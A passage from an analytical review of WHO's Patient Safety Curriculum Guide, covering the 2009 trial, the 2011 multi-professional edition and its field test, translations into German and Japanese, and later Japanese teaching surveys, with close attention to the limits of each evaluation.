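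Students' views of hospitals changed much less. Their answers changed significantly on only one of the nine questions about the workplace, where they were less inclined to expect criticism from doctors for their mistakes. They still expected criticism from nurses and still thought it would be hard to tell others about an error.

The gains were broader in Topic 5, which deals with errors in more detail. Ratings rose on every question about knowledge, what to do after an error and personal influence over safety, and on all but one question about intentions. The evaluators tested about 40 questions separately, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, so they could expect about two significant results by chance, too few to explain all these gains.

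#### Intentions

The plan to learn from other people's mistakes was the only Topic 5 intention that did not rise. Its average before the teaching was already 4.4 out of 5, so it could have increased by 0.6 at most, a limit known as a ceiling effect. Few medical students will say that they don't plan to learn from mistakes, so the question is a poor test of a course. *Applying interprofessional Team-Based Learning in patient safety* (2018), a small study that reused questions from WHO's student questionnaires, had the same problem. About 90% of its 39 students agreed beforehand that they could prevent incidents by learning from their mistakes, and none of the changes it reported in safety attitudes was statistically significant.

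The evaluators suggested that high starting scores might also explain why intentions did not rise for infection control or medication safety. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because intentions for invasive procedures also started high yet still rose, though only 24 students answered each time. Intention for infection control was measured on a ten-point scale, and the evaluators' chart stops at eight, so the average answer had some room to rise.

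The other infection control results suggest a different explanation. After the teaching, students were more confident that they knew what to do and could do it. Their control beliefs started low and did not change. The evaluators concluded that the students felt able to act but did not feel that the decision was theirs. Similarly, six fifth-year students at one school said in a focus group that safety was easy to learn in theory but harder to practise. Since the course, they had often noticed staff ignoring hand hygiene rules, even staff who had attended training, and they thought pressure of work was one cause.

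Students' intentions improved most clearly after Topic 6, on clinical risk, which also had the best response rates. In a scenario about reporting a critical incident, students became more willing to report, more confident and surer of how to do it. These results come from final-stage teaching at one school, and the Dutch doctors' experience suggests that many such intentions would not last once students began working on a ward.

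#### Opinions of the teaching

For five topics, the evaluators collected only students' opinions of the classes. They list human factors among the topics in which reported knowledge increased, but nobody had measured students' knowledge of it beforehand. Students only rated how far they agreed that they had improved, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The average for teamwork was 3.04, almost exactly neutral. One school taught human factors near the end of the final year, and its students complained that this was too late. One of the tutors who taught the topic also wanted it earlier in the year, so that students could see what they had learned in practice before graduating.

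### What tutors said

Very few tutors replied, and they came from only five of the ten schools. Five tutors at one school completed the questionnaire about the guide as a whole, and tutors at four others gave their views on human factors, infection control or medication safety. The evaluators also interviewed three implementation leads, who were responsible for bringing the guide into their schools' teaching.

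Those who replied were positive. All five tutors at the first school had used the guide to prepare and found it useful, and none found the content difficult. But most already knew the subject, and three had taught patient safety before. The guide was meant to help teachers without that experience. The implementation leads, two of whose schools had not taught patient safety before, described a harder task.

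The leads said the most important step was choosing who would run and deliver the teaching. They wanted people with "personal drive", because some colleagues thought patient safety had nothing to do with them. One lead hoped to develop a champion in each specialty. The people chosen then needed time to negotiate for space in the curriculum, train tutors and keep the project moving. WHO's free materials made a course quicker to write, but persuading colleagues still took almost as much work.

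The case studies also saved less time than WHO might have hoped. Tutors valued them mainly as models, and the leads advised schools to find examples from their own hospitals. Even so, it is easier for a teacher in Kathmandu to start with a WHO case and look for a Nepali equivalent than to start with nothing.

Human factors was the most difficult topic. Two of the three leads said it was especially hard to prepare tutors for it because it was new to them. One lead had asked local specialists for help, another wanted to involve a psychologist before teaching it again, and the third planned to involve the university's human factors scientists the following year. A small medical school may have no such specialists nearby.

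Infection control was a familiar subject, but a tutor said it was difficult to coordinate because it needed teachers from microbiology, medicine, surgery and anaesthesia.

Most schools avoided such problems by teaching the topics as separate sessions, usually with the implementation lead or one or two others in charge. This was a sensible way to start, but it means the trial provides little evidence about the full integration that the tutors wanted.

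The evaluators also set up an online discussion board where tutors and students from different schools could exchange ideas. Nobody used it, although one tutor said such a forum would be helpful. This suggests that the online library WHO had proposed in Part A might also get little use.

### How reliable the results are

The trial had no control group. Students answered the second questionnaire a month or two after the teaching, and those on clinical placements might have learned something about error in that time anyway. Fewer students answered the second questionnaire. In Topic 5, at least 178 of the 341 who replied before the teaching did not reply afterwards. If the least interested students were the ones who stopped answering, the average could have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

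Self-rated knowledge is also a weak measure of what students know, since the trainees in the study WHO cited could not identify the gaps in their own knowledge. Students who have just attended a class on error will feel better informed, though some may rate themselves lower because they have discovered how much there is to learn. A short test, such as asking students to classify the errors in a case, would have been more informative.

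The team had only about six months between the guide's release and the start of the trial, so it could not test most of its questionnaires properly. Even the established ones had limitations. *Year 1 medical undergraduates knowledge of and attitudes to medical error* (Flin, Patey and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the Topic 1 questionnaire on 296 first-year students in Britain. Three of its five scales fell below the usual standard for internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions on the same subject did not agree closely enough. The knowledge scale was the most consistent, so the rise in self-rated knowledge is more trustworthy than the changes in attitudes. The trial used the questionnaire around the world within months, although the same researchers had warned that it would need further work before being used outside Britain.

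The trial also used the guide only in English. The evaluators had no facilities for translation, so WHO could recruit only schools whose students could answer in English. Some students may still have misunderstood the questions. More importantly, the trial provides little evidence about schools that teach in French, Arabic or Chinese, where a teacher would first have to translate the guide or wait for a translation.

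The evaluators also did not find out how long the gains lasted. They gave schools postcards for students to leave an email address for later contact, but only a few came back, all from one school. After the team's earlier course at Aberdeen, only students' knowledge and sense of control were still higher a year later. *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety* (2018), a study of a different course at four Australian medical schools, is more encouraging. Four of nine attitudes improved over a period that ended a year after the teaching did. However, that course had eight two-hour modules, considerably more than most of the WHO trial schools managed.

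The trial was not fully independent. WHO paid for it and recruited the schools. Aberdeen, the evaluators' own university, took part, and so did Sydney, where Walton had led the writing of the guide. Staff at both knew the material unusually well. The two universities also had about 420 of the roughly 950 students in a single year group across the ten schools. The evaluators had promised anonymity and identified schools only by number, so readers cannot recalculate the results without Aberdeen and Sydney. The school that supplied two-thirds of the Topic 5 questionnaires was almost certainly Aberdeen, Sydney or New Delhi, because no other school had enough students.

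These weaknesses undermine the findings about learning more than the findings about use. Schools in nine countries taught from the guide within two years of its release, and all ten schools said they would keep and develop the teaching. The trial is reasonable evidence that a school with a committed organiser can teach a few topics, at least in English, but poor evidence that the teaching makes doctors safer. The evaluators called for further study of long-term effects in the workplace.

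WHO intended to use the results to improve later editions. But the evaluators' report is dated August 2011, and according to Leotsakos and colleagues, WHO launched the multi-professional edition that October. WHO therefore had little time to act on the findings, unless the evaluators had shared them earlier.

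## The 2011 multi-professional edition and its field test

WHO began work on a new edition in January 2010, four months into the first trial, according to its *Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* (2011). Some of the trial's findings seem to have reached the writers in time. The guide's acknowledgements list Rona Patey, first author of the Aberdeen evaluation, as a consultant, and a fact sheet issued before publication (WHO, 2011) reported that teachers and students had valued the 2009 guide highly.

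### Why WHO included five professions

Dentists, doctors, midwives, nurses and pharmacists share responsibility for the same patients but mostly train apart. Leotsakos and colleagues listed this separation as one cause of weak safety teaching, and they wanted students of different professions to take some classes together. They also cited an international commission on health education, which had criticised professional training for teaching teamwork badly. The 2009 guide included a topic on teamwork but was written only for medical schools.

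A case in the medication topic shows what a pharmacist can add to doctors' care. Its author, Jiri Vlcek, is a professor of clinical pharmacy in Prague who joined the working group for this edition. The patient, Mary, has been seeing a neurologist, an endocrinologist, a rheumatologist and general practitioners. Her list of medicines has 19 entries, eight of them for pain. Tramadol, an opioid painkiller, is listed under both the neurologist and the general practitioners. A pharmacist goes through the list with her, explains which anti-inflammatory painkillers she should not combine, and stresses that she must tell her doctors what she takes. By her second visit she is satisfied with her pain relief.

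Each prescription may have looked reasonable to the doctor who wrote it. The class discusses how every professional treating a patient could find out what the others have prescribed, and what a pharmacist should tell people who buy painkillers over the counter. Medical students could learn much from this case, but pharmacy students will have to do the pharmacist's part.

Cost was another consideration. Barraclough and Walton noted in their foreword that professional education received only 2% of the US$5.5 trillion the world spent on health. Five professions sharing one free guide would not each have to pay for their own.

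### What changed from 2009

The biggest change was in the working group, which now included representatives of the international associations of dentists, doctors, midwives, nurses and pharmacists, as well as a student and a patients' representative. More than 50 experts contributed. Barraclough remained expert lead and Walton lead author. The associations also wrote forewords, which a nursing or pharmacy lecturer could show to sceptical colleagues.

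The eleven topics stayed in the same order, but WHO gave several of them more practical titles. For example, "Introduction to quality improvement methods" became "Using quality-improvement methods to improve care".

WHO still states that the guide covers 16 of the 22 Australian learning topics, but its table now marks all 22 as covered. The figure of 16 is probably left over from 2009. The six additions are consent, evidence-based practice, information technology, continuity of care, workplace learning and workplace teaching. Some of this coverage is thin. WHO describes the two workplace topics as only "indirectly covered", and evidence-based practice appears as the use of guidelines in Topics 9, 10 and 11. Consent is more prominent. WHO added it to the sample lecture on blood transfusion, and one set of examination questions for nursing and midwifery students begins with a patient about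 to have surgery who has not signed her consent form.

The advice to teachers changed most for human factors, the topic that had given tutors the most trouble in the first trial. WHO now warned that the topic might challenge teachers as well as students, and recommended holding a separate session, inviting an engineer or psychologist to lecture, and holding a small-group discussion afterwards. In the model timetable for an integrated degree, the topic moved from the first year to the second, still much earlier than the final-year teaching that students in the trial had complained about.

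Other revisions were less helpful. The section on problem-based learning still has both versions of the case about Jeremy, the boy with the penicillin allergy, but WHO cut the list of discussion questions and the sample learning objectives, which a tutor new to the subject would have needed. WHO also missed some old mistakes, including the wrong topic number for sterile precautions and the mismatched instructions in the sample practical examination.

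Much of the rewriting for other professions consisted of small wording changes. The new edition changed the 2009 guide's description of a tutorial "at the bedside" to "bedside/chairside" to include dentistry. The paragraph on where a topic might fit now mentions a physiotherapy student learning about hip and knee replacements. WHO acknowledged that it could not provide examples for every profession and asked schools to add their own literature, so a pharmacy school, for instance, would need to find pharmacy articles and data. This request was reasonable, but it left the most work to the professions that the 2009 guide had omitted.

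### How the field test worked

Farley, Zheng and colleagues (2015) reported the evaluation in *Field Test of the World Health Organization Multi-Professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide*. WHO identified 14 schools, but one in Europe and one in the Western Pacific withdrew because of timetabling difficulties. The remaining 12 were evenly spread across WHO's regions.

| WHO region | Universities in the field test |
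|---|---|
| Africa | Gondar, Ethiopia; Zimbabwe |
| Americas | Del Salvador, Argentina; National Autonomous University of Mexico |
| Eastern Mediterranean | Cairo, Egypt; Jordan University of Science and Technology |
| Europe | Athens, Greece; West of Scotland, Britain |
| South-East Asia | All India Institute of Medical Sciences; Peradeniya, Sri Lanka |
| Western Pacific | University of the Philippines; Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia |

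Ten of the twelve schools were in low- and middle-income countries. Gondar and Del Salvador had also taken part in the first trial, though with medical students. This time seven schools taught students of nursing, five dentistry, three midwifery and one pharmacy, with some teaching more than one group. There were too few schools to compare the professions. The evaluators also did not measure whether students learned more when professions shared a class, although this expected benefit had been one of the main arguments for the new edition.

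Each school chose at least four topics and taught them in its usual way. Teaching began in September 2011 at the earliest, the month before the guide's official launch. WHO lists the evaluation as running from January to December 2012 on its web page *Patient safety guidance and tools / Education and training*.

The evaluators interviewed the implementation leads, the teachers and the schools' executives, mostly by telephone. They spoke to the leads early and late in the teaching to see whether their views had changed. Students filled in one questionnaire before the teaching and another within two months of its end. Both contained the same 23 questions about perceptions and attitudes, taken from the first trial, and a test of two to four questions on each topic the school had chosen. In all, 1,410 students replied before the teaching and 1,036 afterwards.

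The test was a real improvement. In the first trial, students had only rated their own knowledge.

### What students knew before and after

On average, students answered 10.7% of the test correctly before the teaching and 20.8% afterwards.

| Topic | Students before | Students after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | 508 | 424 | 11.5% | 22.4% |
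| 2. Human factors | 45 | 116 | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| 3. Systems and complexity | 37 | 19 | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| 4. Teamwork | 324 | 176 | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| 5. Learning from errors | 226 | 156 | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| 6. Clinical risk | 138 | 131 | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| 7. Quality improvement | None | None | Not taught | Not taught |
| 8. Patients and carers | 103 | 74 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| 9. Infection control | 268 | 179 | 11.9% | 46.9% |
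| 10. Invasive procedures | 307 | 231 | 15.6% | 38.1% |
| 11. Medication safety | 325 | 290 | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| All topics taught | 1,074 | 904 | 10.7% | 20.8% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the one for clinical risk.

The schools complained that the questions were very difficult, and the score of 20.8% supports them. Guessing at four-option questions would give a score of about 25%, so this cannot have been a simple quiz in which every student picked one of four answers to each question. WHO staff wrote the questions, and the guide's lead author reviewed them. The score shows that students missed most of what the guide's makers chose to ask, but it doesn't show that they knew only a fifth of what they needed to know.

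Comparing topics is also risky because their questions may have differed in difficulty. Students may have gained more in infection control than in medication safety because the teaching was better, or because the questions were easier. Schools also chose different topics, so the two results come from different mixes of students and teachers.

#### Could the change be due to who replied?

Farley and colleagues compared the first and second tests as separate samples, without matching each student's results. For the human factors topic, more than twice as many students took the second test as the first. If weaker students were more likely to skip the second test, the average could have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

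Dropout is unlikely to explain the main result. Suppose that nobody learned anything, that all 904 students who took the second test had also taken the first, and that the 170 who dropped out had all scored zero. The average would then have risen from 10.7% to only 12.7%. Under the same assumptions, the figure for infection control would have been 17.8%, far below the actual 46.9%.

The fall in learning from errors is less certain. Seventy fewer students answered those questions the second time, and if those 70 had averaged about 23% in the first test, their absence alone would account for the drop. Confusing lessons or badly worded questions could also explain it. Farley and colleagues do not explain the fall, and in their discussion they mention the gains in infection control and invasive procedures but not this result. The fall deserved more attention, because Topic 5 teaches students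 how to think about failures of every kind.

The field test is fairly good evidence that students knew more afterwards, but weaker evidence that the guide caused all of the increase. No school had a control group, and students may have learned about infections from other classes or on the wards. They also saw the same questions twice, and a teacher who had seen the first test could have prepared them for the second.

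#### How students rated themselves

Students' opinions of their own knowledge rose much faster than their scores. Before the teaching, 19.2% rated their knowledge of patient safety at 4 or 5 out of 5 on average, compared with 56.3% afterwards. The contrast was sharpest for errors, where the share who felt they knew the types of error in health care rose from 20.3% to 51.1% while test scores on Topic 5 fell. The comparison is not exact, because students at every school rated themselves but only those at schools teaching Topic 5 took that part of the test. It is still a good reason to distrust the self-ratings in the first trial.

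Farley and colleagues give the starting figure for personal influence over safety (how far students felt they could make care safer and speak about errors) as 28.0% in the text but 38.0% in the table. The table is almost certainly right. When every answer counts as yes or no, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of yes answers. The table lists a standard deviation of 48.6%, close to the 48.5% expected for a share of 38.0% and well above the 44.9% expected for 28.0%. The text probably repeats the starting figure for health-care system safety, which appears just before it. The final figure was 55.9%, so the rise was about 18 percentage points rather than the 28 implied by the text.

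The system safety score rose from 28.0% to 41.0%, but the rise is hard to interpret because the score combines agreement that medical error is common with agreement that the student's own country has a safe health system. Agreement with both statements increased, though a student who had understood Topic 1 might well agree more with the first and less with the second.

#### WHO's part in the evaluation

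WHO was much more involved in this evaluation than in the first, which it had paid a university team to carry out. The field test's four authors had all worked on the edition they were testing. Leotsakos belonged to its core team and supervised the editing, Eirini Rousi advised on production, and Donna Farley and Hao Zheng were consultants. WHO staff also entered the survey data. Staff from two of the participating universities, one in Mexico and one in the Philippines, were in the group that revised the guide.

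This matters more for the interviews than for the test scores. Schools that had volunteered for a WHO project, and might want to work with WHO again, had little reason to tell WHO staff that the materials were poor. The test scores may still be right, and the authors did publish the fall in Topic 5 scores.

### What the schools taught, and what they avoided

The schools were strongly positive about the guide. They reported that it gave the subject credibility and that its content suited their cultures, though several had changed the case studies. Teachers found the slides and cases most useful and had more difficulty with the articles and references. One request was for a Spanish translation.

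Only 20.4% of the students had taken a patient safety course before, although the figure ranged from 1.8% at one school to 73.7% at another. Many of the teachers were also new to the subject. The schools found that staff might need more training than expected, and thought it would take several years to achieve the teaching they wanted.

No school taught quality improvement, and one explained that nobody on its staff knew enough about it. Very few students took the tests on human factors or systems, while hundreds took those on medication safety, invasive procedures and infection control. Schools differ in size, so student numbers are only a rough guide to their choices, but the pattern is what one would expect if schools picked the topics closest to what they already taught. Farley and colleagues confirm that the schools considered their own capabilities, their students' needs and their existing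 courses.

This pattern is a problem because the neglected topics cover how to prevent harm from recurring. Students in the field test could learn why surgeons should change their gloves, but none had a class on how a hospital might get all its surgeons to do so. Two medical schools in the first trial taught quality improvement, so the topic can be taught. WHO might have helped more by training a few teachers in each region than by revising the text again.

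### Integration and visibility

Teachers who resisted the guide were often worried about their workload. Schools found they could ease the workload by fitting the topics into existing courses, but patient safety then became less visible. Some schools said they would prefer to teach it separately in the longer term.

The loss of visibility makes patient safety teaching easier to drop. If a nursing school covers infection risk in its class on inserting an intravenous line, a teacher who runs short of time can skip it, because the students still learn to insert the line and nobody else is likely to notice. The school cannot cancel a separate course so quietly. Students are also more likely to recognise patient safety as a subject if it has a name on the timetable and someone in charge of it.

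Leotsakos and colleagues argued instead that the topics belong in subjects such as microbiology and obstetrics, because safety is part of all clinical work and should not be studied in isolation. A separate course can suggest that safety is somebody else's job. But they also wrote that a school must integrate all eleven topics to produce safe clinicians, and none of the twelve schools taught more than a few. Schools that spread a few topics across a degree get little of the benefit of full integration and still make the subject harder to notice.

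The 2011 edition includes models for both separate and integrated teaching, and WHO accepted that some schools might do best with a combination. One sensible combination would be a short separate course, perhaps covering Topics 1 and 5, followed by patient safety cases in later clinical subjects. This would take much less teaching time than eleven separate sessions. Farley and colleagues did not compare the results of separate and integrated teaching, so the case for any of these arrangements rests on the schools' experience rather than on what their students learned.

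### Why dentistry schools struggled

Of the twelve schools, the five that taught dentistry students had the most trouble with the guide. They objected that it assumes medical care in a hospital, whereas most dentists work in small community practices. This was a serious criticism because WHO had written the edition partly for dentistry.

Teachers could adapt part of the guide to dentistry by changing the cases. Replacing an operation on the wrong knee with the removal of the wrong tooth would still teach the lesson about checking. But other parts of the guide assume an organisation that a small practice does not have. Root cause analysis depends on a team from several professions, which a dentist who works with one assistant cannot convene. The dentist may also have no incident reporting system. Dental students need to know how to learn from errors in a practice of two or three people.

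Some other schools found the guide hard to adapt to particular specialties or worried that it might not suit clinics and places with few resources. These problems may stem partly from the Australian framework, whose developers had acknowledged its bias towards hospitals, doctors and nurses. WHO brought in dental experts, but they were revising a text designed for medical students. Farley and colleagues concluded that the guide needed further changes for dentistry.

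### Can students learn to be safe in a classroom?

Kirstine Zinck Pedersen, a Danish researcher on health care organisations, gives reasons to doubt that courses like these make clinicians safer. In *Organizing patient safety*, Pedersen (2018) argued that the patient safety movement relies too heavily on designing failsafe systems. She argued that it creates new dangers by undervaluing practical reasoning and clinicians' "trained safety dispositions", meaning their settled readiness to act in certain ways. For example, an experienced nurse might stop to check a syringe that looks odd, without consciously applying a rule. Pedersen wanted more attention to conduct, habits and learning from experience.

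Pedersen's criticism of safety programmes in general also applies to the guide. If safe habits develop through practice, a 90-minute session may teach students to talk about safety without changing how they work. It could even make them less safe if they trust procedures more than their own judgement. Pedersen and Mesman (2021) took the argument further in *A transactional approach to patient safety*, writing that redesigning systems had not delivered the expected results and that safety depends on how well people act in particular situations.

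Sujan, Furniss and colleagues criticised WHO's curriculum directly in *Resilient Health Care as the basis for teaching patient safety*. They started from the idea that health care constantly adjusts to changing circumstances. Their approach, known as Safety-II, studies how everyday work usually succeeds as well as how it sometimes fails. A course built around errors may give students little idea of the adjustments staff make every day to keep patients safe. Most of the guide's best-developed examples are failures, but the criticism does not entirely apply, since one case is about a nurse who notices a contact lens in time.

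Students can't learn everything from experience, however. Hardly any doctor will ever see vincristine injected into the spine, and nobody should have to cause that error to learn from it, so a classroom is a good place to study such rare disasters. Students can also pick up bad habits from experience. Those in the first trial had watched trained staff ignore hand hygiene rules, and a student who learned only by copying them would have learned to do the same.

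WHO's writers also accepted part of the objection. They advised schools to teach many of the topics after students had some experience of the workplace, and they wrote that knowledge alone would not make anyone a good team player. Leotsakos and colleagues recommended pairing students with patients, simulation, and projects to improve care in hospitals. The guide was therefore not meant only for the classroom, but schools in the field test used their usual teaching methods, and all of them left out quality improvement, the topic best suited to a project on a ward.

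The field test cannot show whether students practised more safely, because the evaluators lacked the time and money to study this. Many of the teachers thought it was too early to tell. The attitude questions were no substitute, because they showed the same ceiling effect as in the first trial. Before any teaching, 93.9% of students already gave favourable answers about learning from mistakes and dealing with their own errors. Afterwards the figure was 95.3%, which was not a significant change.

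Neither of WHO's trials observed anyone at work. A better test would follow graduates who had taken the course and similar graduates who had not. After they had worked for a year, observers could record how often each group cleaned their hands, checked a patient's identity or spoke up about a risk. If the two groups behaved alike, Pedersen's doubts would look justified, at least for the way those schools had taught the guide.

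## Translation and adaptation from 2011 onward

WHO launched the multi-professional edition in Manila on 19 October 2011, the first of a series of launches in its six regions. At the launch, WHO (2011) promised that the guide "will be translated into different languages", but it did not say who would do the work or pay for it. Until a translation appeared, a lecturer in Berlin or Jakarta who wanted to use the new edition had to teach from a foreign-language text or translate it themselves.

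### What WHO allowed

The following month WHO issued its rules for reusing the guide, the *Guide to Reproduction, Adaptation and Translation of WHO Copyright Materials*. WHO (2011) let universities and schools copy the guide and its slides for teaching without asking permission, provided they kept the wording and layout unchanged and did not add their own logo. It also encouraged them to adapt the materials to their needs and resources. Anyone who did so had to remove WHO's logo and print a set sentence saying the new version was based on the WHO guide.

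WHO had to authorise any translation, even of a single topic or set of slides, but it provided an application form only for translating the whole guide. The rules favoured schools that taught in English, because they could adapt the material without first getting permission.

The rule on logos was awkward for teachers everywhere. WHO encouraged them to leave out irrelevant slides and add cases from their own hospitals, but either change counted as an adaptation and meant they could no longer use its emblem. Schools in the field test had reported that the guide gave the subject credibility, so a version that suited a school better might also be less persuasive to sceptical colleagues. WHO's caution is understandable because it could not vouch for text it had never seen.

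The 2018 German edition, *Mustercurriculum Patientensicherheit der Weltgesundheitsorganisation*, sets out who is responsible for mistakes in the translation, a matter the November rules did not cover. WHO granted the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, the right to translate and publish the guide in German. The German editors alone are responsible for the quality and accuracy of the translation, and the English text is binding wherever the two differ.

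The English text contains mistakes, such as mismatched instructions in the sample practical examination. A translator could correct these, but the uncorrected English text would still be authoritative.

WHO has since used a more permissive licence for at least some of its patient safety documents. The Japanese translation of its global action plan, *世界患者安全行動計画2021-2030* (2021), appeared under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone translate the plan for non-commercial purposes without asking permission, if they credit WHO and share the result on the same terms. The translation carries a disclaimer much like the German one, stating that WHO did not make the translation, takes no responsibility for it and treats the English version as binding.

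### Which translations exist

In February 2015, WHO's web page for the *Multi-professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* listed versions in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The Spanish version met a request made during the field test. Editions in other languages followed, though some are hard to date.

| Language | Date | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Autumn 2012 | Tokyo Medical University offered it free online |
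| Chinese | By February 2015 | WHO listed it on its website |
| Spanish | By February 2015 | WHO listed it on its website |
| Indonesian | 2015 | A health foundation produced it |
| German | 2018 | The Charité produced it for Germany, Austria and Switzerland |
| Thai | Unclear | It has more than one volume |
| French (summary) | Unclear | It gives the titles of all eleven topics |

The list is probably incomplete, since the Charité's editors wrote in 2018 that the guide existed in numerous languages. A university nursing faculty hosts the first volume of the Thai edition, WHO's *คู่มือหลักสูตรความปลอดภัยของผู้ป่วยขององค์การอนามัยโลก*. The French summary, WHO's *Le Guide pédagogique de l'OMS pour la sécurité des patients*, explains the guide's purpose and structure and links to the English version, but it does not contain enough material to teach a class.

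The funders of the translated editions are also difficult to identify. The German edition credits the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German charitable foundation. Published accounts of the Japanese edition describe where to find it but not who funded it.

WHO had only a weak way to track use of the guide. On the same web page, it asked people who had downloaded the guide to report doing so. Many teachers presumably never replied, and a download would not show that a school had taught any of its topics.

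### The Indonesian edition of 2015

For Indonesia, only the translation is documented. There is no clear evidence that the health foundation replaced the cases, added anything on Indonesian law or followed up the schools that might have used its edition. No Indonesian school took part in either of WHO's own trials, so they provide no evidence about the guide's use there.

The guide has had some later influence in Indonesia. The textbook *Buku Ajar Patient Safety* includes a section on it in a chapter on educating and training health workers. However, that section may be based on the English version, and it covers much less than a course would.

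### The German edition of 2018

The German edition appeared seven years after the original. Alphatrad, a commercial translation agency in Saarbrücken, translated the text, and the Charité's institute for health and nursing science edited it. Patient safety organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland supported the project.

The German-language edition is called a *Mustercurriculum*, or model curriculum, which sounds firmer than a guide. It keeps the twelve chapters for teachers, the eleven topics in their original order, and the forewords from WHO and the professional associations. Much of the foreign vocabulary needed explaining. The list of abbreviations keeps English ones such as RCA (root cause analysis), describes them in German, and identifies "VA" as the American department for military veterans. These explanations help German-speaking students follow the American examples but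 do not replace them with local ones.

In their foreword, the editors present the book as a German-language version of WHO's text and mention no new cases or legal guidance. Legal guidance would have been difficult to include in a single edition for three countries, each with its own rules for the health professions. Lecturers would have to provide this guidance themselves.

In the foreword, Charité's editors complained that patient safety did not appear consistently in the laws, licensing regulations, examination rules and curricula of all the regulated health professions. Schools also rarely offered regular classes that taught the subject to several professions together. The editors hoped their edition would encourage new teaching, but they had no power over these rules.

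There is little evidence of later use. Aktionsbündnis Patientensicherheit (2024), Germany's patient safety coalition, lists the edition among the sources for its catalogue of competencies, but the coalition had supported the translation, so this hardly shows that the guide had reached new readers. German medical schools also had an alternative in the catalogue of patient safety learning objectives that the German Association for Medical Education released in 2016, two years before the translation. Even if teaching has increased since 2018, it would be hard to know how much of the increase was due to WHO's guide.

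### The Japanese edition and how teachers adapted it

Japan acted much faster. *外科領域におけるノンテクニカルスキルの教育訓練プログラム開発とその評価システムの構築に関する研究*, Takahiro Souma's report on surgeons' non-technical skills for a health ministry research programme, dates the completed translation to autumn 2012. Souma, then deputy director of Sakakibara Memorial Hospital, promoted the guide widely, and in 2013 he lectured on it to a pharmacy council and to the national societies for dental and medical education.

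Souma also presented it at a seminar for university hospitals in May 2013. In his slides, *WHO患者安全カリキュラム多職種版について* (Souma, 2013), he described a 272-page edition in 13 files, with teaching slides, and recommended it as a textbook for everyone in health care, including senior staff who had never studied patient safety.

The slides contain two good examples of what teachers have to add to a translation. In the first, WHO advises health workers to use generic names for medicines, but Souma noted that the health ministry's policy was to use product names. A translator has to reproduce WHO's advice faithfully, so the teacher has to tell the class that it conflicts with national policy, and preferably what to do about it.

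The second example concerns consent. Japanese doctors use the slang term *muntera*, from the German words for mouth and therapy, for the talk in which they explain a treatment to a patient. Souma pointed out that such a talk aims to win the patient over, whereas in informed consent the patient decides. A Japanese student might easily confuse the two, and an Australian author would have had no reason to mention the difference.

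A working group from the national university hospitals adapted the guide more systematically. As Homma (2018), in *医療安全教育*, explained, the group kept WHO's eleven topics and added ten subjects that it considered necessary in Japan:

- basic legal knowledge
- medical litigation
- unnatural deaths, which doctors in Japan must report to the police
- the system for investigating medical accidents
- medical records
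- medical devices
- personal information
- confidentiality
- medical waste
- the behavioural psychology of Japanese people

The last item raises the question of how far patient safety is the same everywhere. Souma, following the guide, wrote that its principles apply in every culture. For example, nurses and pharmacists should speak up when a more senior doctor is about to make an error. He may well be right about the principle, but the best way to teach a newly qualified nurse to interrupt a professor could differ between Osaka and Sydney.

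Adding the Japanese topics would also double the length of the course, when lack of teaching time was already one of the main obstacles. Homma recommended about ten hours of mainly practical teaching for WHO's topics and another ten hours of lectures for the Japanese ones.

### What Japanese universities taught before and after the translation

Unlike the other two cases, Japan has surveys from both before and after the translation. Homma's group asked the deans of medical and dental faculties at national universities what their faculties had taught in the 2011 academic year. Of 53 universities, 48 replied. They devoted an average of 10.3 class periods to patient safety, with a range of 1 to 28.

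Infection control received by far the most time. Quality improvement, patient involvement and human factors were among the least taught of WHO's topics, and most universities taught almost nothing about accident investigation, medical devices or medical waste. Schools in WHO's field test also chose infection control over quality improvement, even though they were choosing from the guide and these universities were not. Schools seem to teach the topics they have teachers for, whether or not they use a guide.

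The hospitals' education committee repeated the survey in 2018, when the translation had been free online for about six years. *A Questionnaire Survey on Teaching of Patient Safety Topics to Medical Students* (Toyabe, Toda and colleagues, 2021) reports replies from 34 of 46 universities. They covered a median of seven of WHO's eleven topics and four of the ten Japanese subjects. Most teaching was still by lecture, and practical work made up between 10% and 30% of classes. Hours and content still varied widely, and the team concluded that the situation had not changed since 2011.

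This result is disappointing because conditions had become much more favourable. According to Homma, the education ministry revised its model core curriculum for medicine in response to WHO's guides, and the 2016 version treats safe care as one of a doctor's basic competencies. Toyabe (2022), in *医療安全教育*, counted 115 mentions of safety in that version, compared with 25 in the 2007 one. From 2016, the government also required advanced hospitals to have a full-time doctor, nurse and pharmacist in their safety departments. Toyabe's committee had expected these specialists to take on more of the teaching, but no more than half the universities involved them.

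The surveys do not prove that the translation had no effect. The first went to deans and the second to hospital safety departments, who may know less about what other lecturers teach. Fewer universities replied the second time, and neither survey covered private medical schools. The revised core curriculum also had only two years to influence teaching. Most importantly, both surveys counted topics, not the materials teachers used. A lecturer who replaced old notes on infection control with WHO's slides might have taught a much better class without changing the count. Still, if a free Japanese text had been enough to bring human factors and quality improvement into most timetables, coverage should have risen noticeably by 2018.

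Ten years after the WHO guide was translated into Japanese, Toyabe still wanted what he called a Japanese version, detailed enough for teachers to use immediately. This would be an adaptation for Japanese teaching, with cases, methods and assessments ready for class, as the original had for WHO's eleven topics. The list of ten subjects identified what such a version should contain, but teachers still had to write the lessons.

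Even after the Japanese translation was finished, universities would have to make room for it in their timetables. Homma attributed the differences between universities partly to a lack of specific national guidance and partly to who made the decisions. In the 2011 survey, only about 30% of patient safety managers sat on the committee that planned the safety curriculum, so most had no say in whether students learned from the 272-page guide.

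## Uptake in low- and middle-income countries

Even in Japan, which had government support and a free Japanese translation of the guide, teaching had changed little by 2018. Low- and middle-income countries, those below the World Bank's high-income threshold, usually have fewer teachers and less money. The field test showed that schools in these countries can use the guide, but those schools had volunteered for a WHO project. It is harder to find out what other schools did, or what the field test schools did after the evaluation ended.

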